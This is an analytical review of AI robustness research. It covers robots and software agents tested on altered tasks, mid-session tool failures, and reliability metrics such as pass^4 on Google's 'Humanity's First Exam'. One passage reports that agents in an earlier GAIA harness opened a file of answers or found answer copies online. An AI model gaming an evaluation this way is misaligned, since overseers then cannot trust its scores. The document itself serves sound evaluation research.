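In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded failures of this kind in their own vision-language-action model of the same name. The model scored 85.7% on LIBERO-Pro's reworded instructions and 20.4% on the benchmark's new tasks, so it has a milder form of the same problem. When told to turn the stove off, it turned the burner on in both recorded failures, as it had in training. When told to put a wine bottle on the stove, it carried the bottle to the rack, the destination it was trained on, in two of six recorded failures.

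Yang and colleagues call this pattern systematic, but the robot returned the bottle to the rack in only four of the eight failures. The wine bottle is the better example of an adaptation failure, because the researchers also recorded Leap-VLA putting it on the stove, so the model could make the movement at least some of the time. The stove knob is a less clear example, because the demonstrations may have shown it turning only one way.

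These are also Leap-VLA's failures, not π0.5's. A similar check on π0.5 would take little work, because the simulator tracks where every object ends up. For each of the 260 failures with a new destination, someone could record whether the bowl ended up on the old destination, on another surface or where it started. If most of the bowls were on the old destination, the habit explanation would be hard to dispute.

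### When the physical skill is in doubt

In LIBERO, a new destination calls for a familiar type of movement, but other altered tasks need movements the robot may never have learned. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal of each task and changes the scene so that the usual solution might no longer work. In one task, a two-armed robot has to get a cube out of a cup. In harder versions, the cube is deep inside the cup, or the cup is stuck to the table. The benchmark has 30 basic tasks and 200 tasks in total.

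The researchers trained several models on human demonstrations of ten basic tasks, then tested them on those tasks and their altered versions. π0.5 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts on the basic tasks and 8.2% on the altered ones. That drop is hard to interpret because π0.5 succeeded in 4% or less of attempts on seven of the ten basic tasks, so its success rate on those had little room to fall. More than half of the average drop came from one dominoes task, where its success rate fell from 74% to 52.5%.

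GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot without training on the demonstrations, scored 35.0% on the basic tasks and 27.7% on the altered ones. It had only ten attempts at each basic task, so the difference could be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues also tried to separate planning from movement. They gave GPT-4o the exact state of every object and had it choose the actions, which the simulator carried out without error. This planner solved 60.8% of the basic tasks and 44.4% of the altered ones. When the researchers replaced the perfect movements with a controller they had programmed, the scores fell to 7.0% and 4.8%, so physical execution caused most of the second system's failures. But movement errors can't explain why the planner with perfect movements scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered tasks. Either it failed to find the new solutions or the altered tasks were harder,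 as many were meant to be.

One task involves building a tower to hold a ball. The planner with perfect movements solved it every time in its basic form and 87.5% of the time in its altered forms, while π0.5 and GPT-6 Astra never succeeded at either. A workable plan evidently existed, so the obstacle was probably movement or perception. (The planner knew where everything was, while the other two had to work from camera images.)

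Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate weak reasoning from missing skills in the trained models. For example, an altered task may require scooping when no demonstration included it. A component test would help here too. The evaluator could put the right tool in place, tell the robot to scoop, and see whether it can.

### Brief training as a test

Another way to investigate a failure is to train the model on a few of the altered tasks and see what happens. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed this method for language models in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019). The name compares the altered examples to a small dose of a disease. After the training, the evaluator tests the model on new altered examples and on the original ones. There are three possible outcomes:

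- The model now does well on both. The altered examples were within its reach, and the original training data probably contained too few like them.
- The model still fails the altered examples and does as well as before on the originals. This points to a weakness in the model itself, although more training might still overcome it.
- The model gets worse at the originals. The new examples have pulled it away from what the originals require, perhaps because the two sets conflict or differ in some superficial way.

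The first outcome is good news for a developer, but it doesn't show whether the model had the skill beforehand. The training may have taught the model part of the skill, just as the code supplied for the letter puzzles may have handled part of the task.

Hou and Zhao retrained π0.5 on various mixtures of new and original tasks:

| Tasks used in training | New tasks tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
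| 1 new | The same one | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new and 1 original | The same 5 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new and 40 original | The same 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The same 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new and 40 original | The same 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Hou and Zhao explain the rise to 90% as memorisation, although it looks like the first outcome. A model trained on one task can learn to make the new movement whenever it sees that scene, without using the instruction. They don't report whether this version of π0.5 could still do the original task there.

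The score fell to 28% when the training included six tasks, probably not because of too little training. The single-task model had 20,000 training steps, while the six-task model had 200,000, or about 33,000 per task if they were evenly divided. The six-task model apparently had more trouble learning which movement goes with which instruction. With 45 tasks, each would have had only about 4,400 steps, so too little training could explain much of the drop to 4%.

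The model trained on 16 new and 40 original tasks showed a mixture of the second and third outcomes. It scored 20.4% across all 59 new tasks, about the same as before, while its score on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. Its score on new destinations rose only from 0% to 5%.

Hou and Zhao retrained only one model, π0.5, using a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and this didn't fix its difficulty with varied instructions. They conclude that current vision-language-action models have a fundamental difficulty with such instructions, which is a broader claim than their experiments support. Tang and colleagues' model, which learned in a different way, succeeded in most of its episodes with new tasks.

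### Revealing a skill or teaching one

The amount of training is one clue to whether the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. If success returns after three or four examples, too few to learn the movement from scratch, the model probably had most of the skill already. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of a single new task. That could easily have been enough to teach the task, since their training data contained only about 42 demonstrations for each original task. An evaluator could train separate copies of the model on 1, 5, 20 and 50 examples and compare their progress with that of a model known to lack the skill.

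The other clue is whether the improvement carries over to changes that weren't in the training. Suppose a robot that always puts the bowl on the plate gets some training on putting it on the stove. The evaluator then tests it with three instructions:

| What the training did | Told "stove" | Told "cabinet" | Told "plate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the robot to use the named destination | Stove | Cabinet | Plate |
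| Taught it one more task | Stove | Plate or stove | Plate |
| Replaced the old habit with a new one | Stove | Stove | Stove |

All three robots would score perfectly on the task they trained on, the only task Hou and Zhao tested in their single-task experiment. The cabinet is the most informative test because no example showed the robot what to do with it. Success there would suggest that the robot could already find a cabinet and put a bowl on it, and had only needed training that made it use the last word of the instruction.

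In a July 2026 study of software agents, Lv, Wu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to look up places and prices with a set of tools. After ordinary training, the model did much worse when they changed how the tools worked. They then repeated the training with altered examples making up 30% of the data, using three kinds of alteration separately and together.

The first three columns of results show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unaltered tasks. The last column shows how often the model correctly stopped when a necessary tool had failed and there was no alternative.

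| Altered training examples | Familiar tool now forbidden | Told to switch tools | Order of tools reversed | Stopped when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Renamed or reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| Unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

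Training helped mostly with the kind of change it resembled. Practice with fatal errors, for example, taught the model to stop but did little for anything else. The main exception is that practice with renamed tools cut the loss on reversed tool orders from 28.0 points to 10.6, although renaming a tool doesn't change when to use it. The model could probably work out a new order already and began to do so once it had to pay attention to the tools' descriptions.

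A lack of transfer is harder to interpret. The model may have had some ability to stop even though practice with the other two kinds of change hardly affected how often it did so. Before any of this training, the original Qwen model stopped correctly 12.2% of the time. Ordinary training, in which every task had a solution, then nearly eliminated this behaviour. The fatal-error examples may have restored and strengthened it instead of teaching it from nothing.

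Lv and colleagues say the training examples contained none of the specific variations in the test. However, they describe the unexpected feedback as including messages that redirect the model to another tool, and the second test does the same. The improvement on that test, from −45.3 to −3.2, is therefore weak evidence of transfer to an unseen kind of change. Leaving out information the model needs would be a stronger test of whether it had learned when to stop. Lv and colleagues included such questions when they evaluated ordinary training, but not in the main results for the altered training.

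To check for transfer in a robot, Yang and colleagues gave Leap-VLA instructions that mentioned objects missing from the scene. It nearly always handled whatever was there instead. They then trained it on 240 episodes in which the right response was to stay still. It moved less afterwards but was still active in 41% of video frames, both for combinations of scene and instruction it had seen in training and for new ones. When they added written scene descriptions and examples of feasible tasks to the training, the robot stayed still for both seen and new combinations and completed all 20 attempts at feasible tasks.

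An earlier version included a component trained to judge whether the instruction matched the scene. All its examples of mismatches came from one set of scenes and all its examples of matches came from others, so it learned to recognise the scenes and blocked every task in the first set, including the feasible ones. Training it on both kinds of example in the same scenes fixed this.

The final version could still have a shortcut. Every mismatched instruction came from a different LIBERO suite, while the feasible ones came from the scene's own suite. A robot could therefore pass by staying still whenever an instruction looked unfamiliar, without checking for the object. The judging component probably does more than that, because its written explanations correctly named the missing objects whenever it blocked a task. The robot's own behaviour could be tested with an instruction from another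 suite that mentions only objects in the scene. If the robot still didn't move, it would have learned to recognise unfamiliar instructions rather than to look for missing objects.

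## Software agents whose instructions and tools are altered

Researchers have altered software agents' instructions, notes and tools, sometimes before a task begins and sometimes partway through it. Evaluators can read every action these agents take, and often the reasoning behind it, whereas with robots they had to infer a habit from where the bowl ended up.

An agent's language model uses a tool, such as a calendar search or a file reader, by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding scaffold, or harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model sees next. The model is given only the tool's name, its description and the list of inputs it accepts. If someone changes how the tool works without updating the description, the model can detect the change only from the results.

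### Twelve kinds of altered task

In October 2026, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested agents on tasks with one altered component. They chose four components and changed each in three ways. Their examples come from a programming task:

| Component | Missing information | Redundant information | Incorrect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Leave out how long to store some data | Add an old request to deploy the software | Name the wrong branch of the code |
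| The procedure to follow | Omit a required approval | Keep an obsolete review process beside the current one | Say to merge the code before testing it |
| Earlier conversation | Drop the error report needed for the diagnosis | Include a discussion of another project | Attribute a setting to the wrong module |
| The tool descriptions | Hide a required input | List the same operation under several names | Write "search-code" for a tool named "search_code" |

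The wrong branch is an odd example, since an agent that uses the branch named in the request is doing what the user asked.

The researchers used language models to choose, write and check the edits. The checking model had to confirm that only the intended component had changed, that the goal and the correct answer were the same, that there was still at least one way to succeed, and that the task would still run. If an edit failed any check, the researchers generated a new one.

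The researchers took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and made all 12 kinds of edit to every task, so each model had 300 altered runs per benchmark. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers long tasks across several software applications, and scores each task as solved or not.

This table gives each model's scores before and after the edits, with relative degradation in brackets. The index, published by the company Artificial Analysis, measures general capability.

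| Model | Index | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
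| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (31.7%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22.1%) |
| Average | | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

The two DeepSeek models had similar clean scores on APEX-Agents and are one point apart on the index, but altering the inputs lowered Flash's APEX-Agents score by 41 points and Pro's by less than 4. Pro may have had some advantage because it had chosen which edits suited each task. But on Toolathlon the two models lost almost the same share of their scores, so Pro doesn't seem to cope better with altered inputs in general.

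More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. With only ten models, the test could easily miss a moderate link. Kimi-K3's loss of 2.5% on APEX-Agents is hard to interpret, because its clean score was the lowest of the ten and well below that of its predecessor, Kimi-K2.6.

Pro's score of 80.3 shows that most of the altered APEX-Agents tasks were still solvable. No model reached 30% on Toolathlon after the edits, so the evidence that its altered tasks were still solvable comes mainly from the checking model.

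### What the clean runs leave open

Each model attempted each clean task only once. On Toolathlon, one lucky or unlucky run therefore changes the clean score by 4 points, and the average drop of 6.6 points amounts to fewer than two tasks per model. (GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34% would be eight and a half tasks out of 25, so that figure may be wrong.)

Chance is still unlikely to explain the overall result, because all ten models did worse on both benchmarks. Flash's scores also suggest that its results were fairly stable. It solved 7 of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks. Those 7 tasks have 84 altered versions, of which it failed 20 and solved 64. Its overall score of 21.4% on 300 altered runs also implies 64 successes, so it apparently failed all 216 altered runs of the tasks it had failed in their clean form. If luck had decided many of the clean results, some of those 216 runs should have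 succeeded.

A bigger problem is that some altered runs contained text that the clean runs lacked. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so a language model had to invent one before removing a fact or adding an error. The researchers also added the altered plans to the request. The agent might do worse because it was given a plan, even if the plan had no faults. To rule this out, the study needed a neutral edit that added an accurate plan or conversation.

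In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for a target that earned $466 million. The answer was therefore (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. In the altered version, the invented conversation contained a plan that left out the 17.1, although the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and answered $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition. It had solved the clean task, so it could do the reasoning. Testing it with a complete version of the plan as a control could show whether it failed because of the gap or because it stopped reasoning independently once it had a plan.

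When a missing fact isn't available anywhere else, the agent has to ask a simulated user, who then supplies it. The clean tasks didn't test whether an agent would ask. An agent could fail because it didn't recognise the gap or because it rarely asks users anything. This ambiguity affects the main Toolathlon result, that removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any other edit. A component test could use very easy requests with an obvious gap, such as "Book the meeting room" with no time given, and count how often the agent asks.

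An incorrect tool description may give the agent no sign that anything is wrong. In one edit, the description of a file-reading tool was changed to say that it could open only certain types of file. The tool still worked on all the files it could open before, so an agent that believed the description would avoid using it on other types and never see an error. In a separate analysis of Hunyuan-3-High, false descriptions reduced success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for adding a fake tool and 5.3 for removing a real one. But these are net losses of four runs out of 19, one out of 23 and one out of 19, so the difference could be due to chance.

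### Thirty failures after a clean success

Xu and colleagues read the transcripts of all 30 runs in which Flash failed an altered task after solving the clean one. In 27 of them, Flash never wrote that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it clearly identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never wrote that someone might have altered its instructions, notes or tools. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps.

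The paper concludes that agents rarely notice when their inputs are wrong. The audit is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it covers only failed runs of one model. Runs in which the agent noticed a problem and fixed it would count as successes, so the audit would have excluded them. Reading the transcripts of the 64 altered Toolathlon tasks on which Flash succeeded would show whether it expressed doubt more often when it succeeded. The researchers also told the model that wrote the edits to leave no trace of tampering, and an edit that only adds irrelevant material contains no error to notice.

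The audit also covers little of the largest drop in the study, Flash's 41-point loss on APEX-Agents. Over 300 runs, that loss equals about 123 full marks. The audit includes only ten runs from that benchmark, which can account for at most ten of those marks. Most of the rest presumably came from runs that earned partial credit.

### Agents that lose little

Other tests have found much smaller losses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of questions that may require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. They measured robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by ordinary accuracy, and they counted any ratio above 1 as 1.

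Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives the results for three kinds of change:

| Change | Share of accuracy kept | Agents that kept at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool failures | 62% to 100% | 14 of 15 |
| Different formatting | 91% to 100% | 13 of 15 |
| Reworded questions | 66% to 100% | 2 of 15 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully but remain vulnerable to superficial changes of wording. The evidence on technical failures is limited because few of the failures reached the agents. The test made 20% of tool calls fail at first, but according to the published code, the harness then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries would fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of all tool calls would return a fault to the agent.

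The formatting changes to GAIA were also mild. One example changes a question about the population of Paris by adding "please" and "thank you", removing a capital letter and writing out the date. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the researchers also changed the tools, for example by renaming the input "reservation_id" to "reservationId". Most models' scores again fell only slightly. But the new name appeared in the tool's description, so the agent only had to read it, which is much easier than dealing with a wrong description.

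Changes in content, as well as wording, may have caused the losses on reworded questions. GPT-4o rewrote the questions to resemble hurried typing, with abbreviations and sentence fragments. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Other rewrites might omit a detail that the agent needs to give the exact answer GAIA requires.

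An agent can also look robust because it looks up answers instead of solving the task, since rewording a question would then make little difference. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the harness let agents open a file containing the GAIA answers, and that some agents found copies online. The team fixed these faults before producing the final results.

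### A tool that stops working partway through

All these edits were in place before the agent began, except the simulated faults, which came and went at random. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) instead tests what happens when a previously reliable tool stops working during a session. The design draws on Luchins's experiment and on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

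In the main version, the agent handles 90 requests to arrange meetings. It has three groups of five tools, and all the tools do the same job, finding a free time. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a bare failure message. Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25.

After the 40th request, Ye saved the session and continued it in three branches. In the first, A became reliable again, in the second, C became reliable for the first time, and in the third, the control, B stayed reliable. All three branches start from the same history, so a difference between them should come from the change or from ordinary variation between runs. Ye branched each session again after request 65 and repeated the procedure 16 times for each of the four main models.

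Ye's main measure is the target share, the fraction of calls to the three groups that go to the working group. Multiplying the shares from the period after each scheduled change gives "set-shifting accuracy". An agent can score low without failing. If it always calls one tool from each group, it will always reach a working tool, but its target share will be only a third. After two changes, its accuracy will be 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.11.

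For this reason, the percentage of requests completed is a better guide to whether the agent coped. A request counts as completed if the agent calls a working tool, uses any supporting tools it needs and avoids forbidden actions. These are the results between requests 41 and 65:

| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
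| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 completed most requests even after the change to C, but only about a quarter of its calls went to the working group. Even when nothing had changed, about half its calls went to groups that no longer worked or had never worked. Trying the other groups wastes calls but also protects the agent against the next change.

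MiMo's 99% after the return to A doesn't show that it adapted. It had usually kept calling tools from both A and B, so it was already using A when A began working again. Only the change to C required it to try something new.

DeepSeek and Gemini tended to settle on one group. In most of their sessions, at least 80% of calls just before the change went to B. When C took over in those sessions and they failed to use it, they nearly always went back to B. This is the clearest evidence of a habit persisting after it stopped being useful. MiMo had settled on B in only 2 of 16 sessions, so its failures can't generally be described as an inability to leave B.

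Ye also added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded, switch groups after a failure and avoid mixing groups. The last two columns give the percentage of requests on which the agent never called the working group when that group was new:

| Model | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Missed the new group without instruction | Missed the new group with instruction |
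|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The instruction covers what to do after a failure, but not when a change will occur or which group will work next. With this help, DeepSeek found the new group every time, so its earlier misses were failures to adapt. The same is true of GPT-5.5, although much of its gain in accuracy came from no longer calling extra tools, which it had been instructed to avoid. The result is inconclusive for MiMo and Gemini, which may be unable to keep track of which tools work or may not have followed the instruction.

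The tools' descriptions also affected the results. In two other settings, Ye described the groups either as rival providers of the same service or as complementary sources that each provide part of the information. With five cloud-storage services, GPT-5.5 called about one group per request when they were described as rivals and all five when they were described as complementary. Calling several groups can therefore be a reasonable response to the description rather than a failure to choose.

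Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, also changed conditions during a task, but without a control like Ye's. Their agents had to collect three keys and reach a door on a grid, with a limited and sometimes inaccurate view, while hazards spread and movement became less reliable. Four of the five models won 34% to 50% of games on the smallest grid and 26% to 38% on the largest. The paper gives no matching scores for a stable grid, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered the scores. Some losses may have been unavoidable, because the standard layout has only two keys in view and collecting the third depends partly on luck. The researchers also varied one condition at a time, but they played only five games at each setting, too few to support their finding that moderate noise sometimes helped.

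### Detecting a change and acting on it

Ye's transcripts show that an agent can note a failure without changing what it does. In one session, DeepSeek used only the group A tools, even after both B and C had taken over. When its searches failed, it wrote, "All failed. Afternoon: 1:30 PM with Room 2A. Draft." It took the time from a tool for comparing time zones, drafted the invitation and used the same failing tools for the next request.

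MiMo made a different mistake. After several failed searches, it wrote that "all tools return false for morning availability" and drafted an email saying that no morning slot was available. It had detected the failures but treated them as information about people's calendars. This reading isn't absurd, because the failure message was so brief and the group B tools MiMo tried had worked until the previous request. But the group A tools had been failing for 25 requests.

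An agent can therefore go wrong at several points, and each calls for a different check:

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets no sign of the change | A false description says that a tool can't open a file | Correct the description |
| The agent misinterprets the sign | It takes a failed search to mean that nobody is free | Ask whether any tools have stopped working |
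| The agent understands the sign but keeps to its routine | It says that a tool has failed and uses it again for the next request | Tell it to switch after a failure |
| The agent can't use the alternative | It chooses a working tool but gives it the wrong inputs | Test that tool alone |

Ye's saved sessions would suit the second check. A researcher could copy a session a few requests after the change and ask the copy which tools still work, while the original continues without the question. If the copy answered correctly but the original kept using the old tools, the model had the information it needed and didn't act on it. But the question might prompt the copy to work out something the original never considered, so a correct answer wouldn't prove that the original had detected the change.

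Ye tested a clearer failure message, which described the tool as temporarily unavailable. It barely changed the set-shifting accuracy of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, and two of four DeepSeek sessions still scored close to zero. A misunderstood message is unlikely to explain those two scores, though the word "temporarily" may have given the agent a reason to try the tool again later. Ye didn't run this test on MiMo, whose transcript suggests that a clearer message could have helped it most.

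## Easy questions that must be answered correctly every time

A model can also fail an unchanged question, then get it right on the next try. Such a random slip needn't mean that the model lacks a skill or that a habit has misled it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) present a benchmark of elementary questions that penalises every slip. They ask whether models fail such questions because they lack the capability or because they use it inconsistently.

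### Easy questions that some model has failed

The exam has 544 prompts, some with pictures, in 136 families, each made up of a seed question and three variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, so they are neutral edits. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The researchers tested 18 models without web search or code. They keep 432 of the prompts private to limit contamination.

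Each seed had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and need no expertise. It also had to be one that a leading model would look absurd for failing. The researchers tried each seed four times on each of five models (GPT-5.5, two versions of Claude and two of Gemini) and kept only those that were answered incorrectly at least once.

A seed can easily satisfy that last rule by chance. If every model got 2% of its answers wrong at random, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, about 33%. Some seeds may therefore have passed the filter without being hard for any model. But the filter also removed questions that all five models always got right, so the exam probably understates how well models do on easy questions in general.

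People also get some of the questions wrong. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher, but the human average doesn't show how consistent any one person would be over repeated attempts.

### Four attempts at four variants

The exam uses three scores for individual prompts:

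- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are right.
- pass@4 is the share of prompts on which at least one of four attempts is right.
- pass^4 is the share of prompts on which all four attempts are right.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical tasks, traces the "at least one" score to research on code generation and the "all" score to τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks.

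The other two scores apply to whole families. Family pass^4 requires right answers on all four attempts at all four variants, 16 in total. Family pass@4 measures occasional success. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean at least one right answer anywhere in the family or at least one on every variant.

Here is an invented family:

| Variant | Four attempts | At least one right? | All right? |
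|---|---|---|---|
| How many mugs have no steam? | Right, right, right, right | Yes | Yes |
| How many bowls have no steam? | Right, right, wrong, right | Yes | No |
| The mugs again, in two rows | Right, right, right, right | Yes | Yes |
| How many cups are not steaming? | Wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong | No | No |

The model gets 11 of 16 answers right, so its pass@1 is 69%. Its pass@4 is 75% and its pass^4 is 50%. The family scores zero on family pass^4, and the single error about bowls would have been enough to cause that. The family passes family pass@4 if the metric requires only one right answer across all variants, but fails if it requires one for each variant.

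The researchers ran each prompt six times. The usual way to calculate pass^4 from six runs is to take the share of the 15 possible sets of four runs in which all four answers are right. A prompt with five right answers would then score 5/15, or 33%. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of 20 tasks for software agents, instead raises each task's success rate to the power of the number of attempts, which would give the same prompt (5/6)⁴, or 48%. Scores with the same name therefore aren't always comparable.

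### What random slips would produce

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but only 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass^4, averaging 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap. This gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 80.1 points.

Any model that makes mistakes will show some gap. If a model is right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 85% of the time. At 98%, the figure is 92%. These figures are close enough to the published scores that random slips might seem to explain the whole gap.

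But a family requires 16 right answers, not four. If errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a model that is right on 96% of single attempts would get all 16 right only 52% of the time, and a model at 98% would do so 72% of the time. Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts, which would predict 70% on family pass^4, but it scored 92.4%.

The gap is too small for random slips to explain, so Astra's errors must be concentrated in a few families. Even if evenly spread slips caused all of its failures on family pass^4, they could affect only about 0.5% of its answers, since 0.995¹⁶ is already about 92%. Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong, so more than three-quarters of its errors need another explanation.

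That conclusion may not hold for weaker models. The lowest family pass^4 was 18.6%, about what a model would score if it were right 90% of the time on every prompt (18.5%). Slips alone could therefore explain the weakest model's result if its single-attempt score is near 90%, but if that score is much lower, its errors are concentrated too.

The agents in *Incident-Arena* show the same clustering on harder work. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts. If its failures were independent, it would succeed three times in a row 21% of the time and five times in a row 7% of the time, but it did so 41% and 33% of the time. It evidently does some tasks dependably and usually fails others. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on single attempts (39.3% versus 37.3%) but worse on five in a row (10.4% versus 13.8%). This shows how a ranking can depend on which score is used,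 though with only 20 tasks the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Counting the errors on each prompt

When a model's errors are concentrated on certain prompts, it may fail those prompts every time or only some of the time. An evaluator needs the number of errors on each prompt to tell which.

Six runs of 544 prompts make 3,264 answers, so Astra's 97.8% corresponds to about 72 wrong ones. This table shows three ways in which those errors could fall, with the family pass^4 that each would produce:

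| Pattern | Errors on each prompt | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread slips | None on 476 prompts, one on 64, two or more on 4 | 70% |
| Unsteady prompts | Three on each of 24 prompts, two of them in each of 12 families | 91% |
| Consistent failures | Six on each of 12 prompts, all in different families | 91% |

Astra's 92.4% rules out the first pattern but can't distinguish between the other two. Family pass@4 might distinguish them, depending on how it is defined. If the metric requires at least one right answer on every variant, a score of 100% rules out the third pattern. If it requires only one right answer anywhere in the family, Astra could have failed a dozen prompts on every run and still scored 100%.

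When a model always fails a prompt, its results on the rest of the prompt's family can help explain why. If it always gets the other three prompts right, it probably has the basic skill, and something about that one version causes the trouble. The answer key could also be wrong, in which case most of the other models should "fail" the same prompt with the same answer. One faulty key would prevent a model that answers correctly from getting a perfect score on that family, lowering its family pass^4 by 0.7 points. A faulty key is less likely for the seeds, because human raters agreed on them, but three-quarters of the prompts are variants.

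Six failures in six runs are fairly good evidence that a model fails consistently, because a model with an even chance of success would fail all six less than 2% of the time. Six successes are weaker evidence of consistency, since a model that is right only 80% of the time would still get all six right about a quarter of the time.

The same problem affects claims that a model has learned something new. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) ran each of 17 tasks five times and called a task newly solved if successes rose from zero. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the models may already have been able to solve some of the tasks counted as newly solved. Most of the gains in that study were on tasks the models had already solved at least once.

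Attempting each task several times can also help to interpret a drop in scores on altered tasks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of a model that attempts ten tasks four times each and succeeds 60% of the time. It might solve six tasks on every attempt and never solve the other four, or it might solve nine tasks at least once but none all four times. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, but the model seems to lack some ability in the first case and is only unreliable in the second.

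Both kinds of loss appeared together in the study's results. The share of tasks solved at least once fell for all 13 models that had four attempts at each task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between that share and the share solved every time also grew, from 9 points to 27. But a drop in the share solved at least once does not prove that a model lost capability. If a model's chance of solving a task fell from 90% to 40%, it would fail all four attempts 13% of the time, even though it could still do the task.

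### When one right answer is weak evidence

Kelly and colleagues treat success on at least one attempt as the ceiling of a model's capability. But a model given four attempts can also succeed by guessing. If it picks answers at random, it will be right at least once 94% of the time when there are two options and 68% of the time when there are four.

The definition also matters across a whole family. A model that guesses among four options on all 16 attempts will get at least one right 99% of the time, but it will get at least one right on every variant only 22% of the time. In the paper's main chart of 12 models, family pass@4 ranges from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 ranges from 18.6% to 92.4%. If family pass@4 requires only one right answer anywhere in the family, those near-perfect scores are very weak evidence of capability.

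Guessing is a bigger problem for some prompts than for others. The answer to the mug question is 4, and a model that could narrow it down to 3, 4 or 5 would be right at least once in four guesses 80% of the time. The answer to the neon-sign question is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Even with only four colours to choose from, a guesser would have one chance in 1,024 on each attempt, so a single success is strong evidence that the model read the sign. (Some accounts of capability would still ask for more than one success.)

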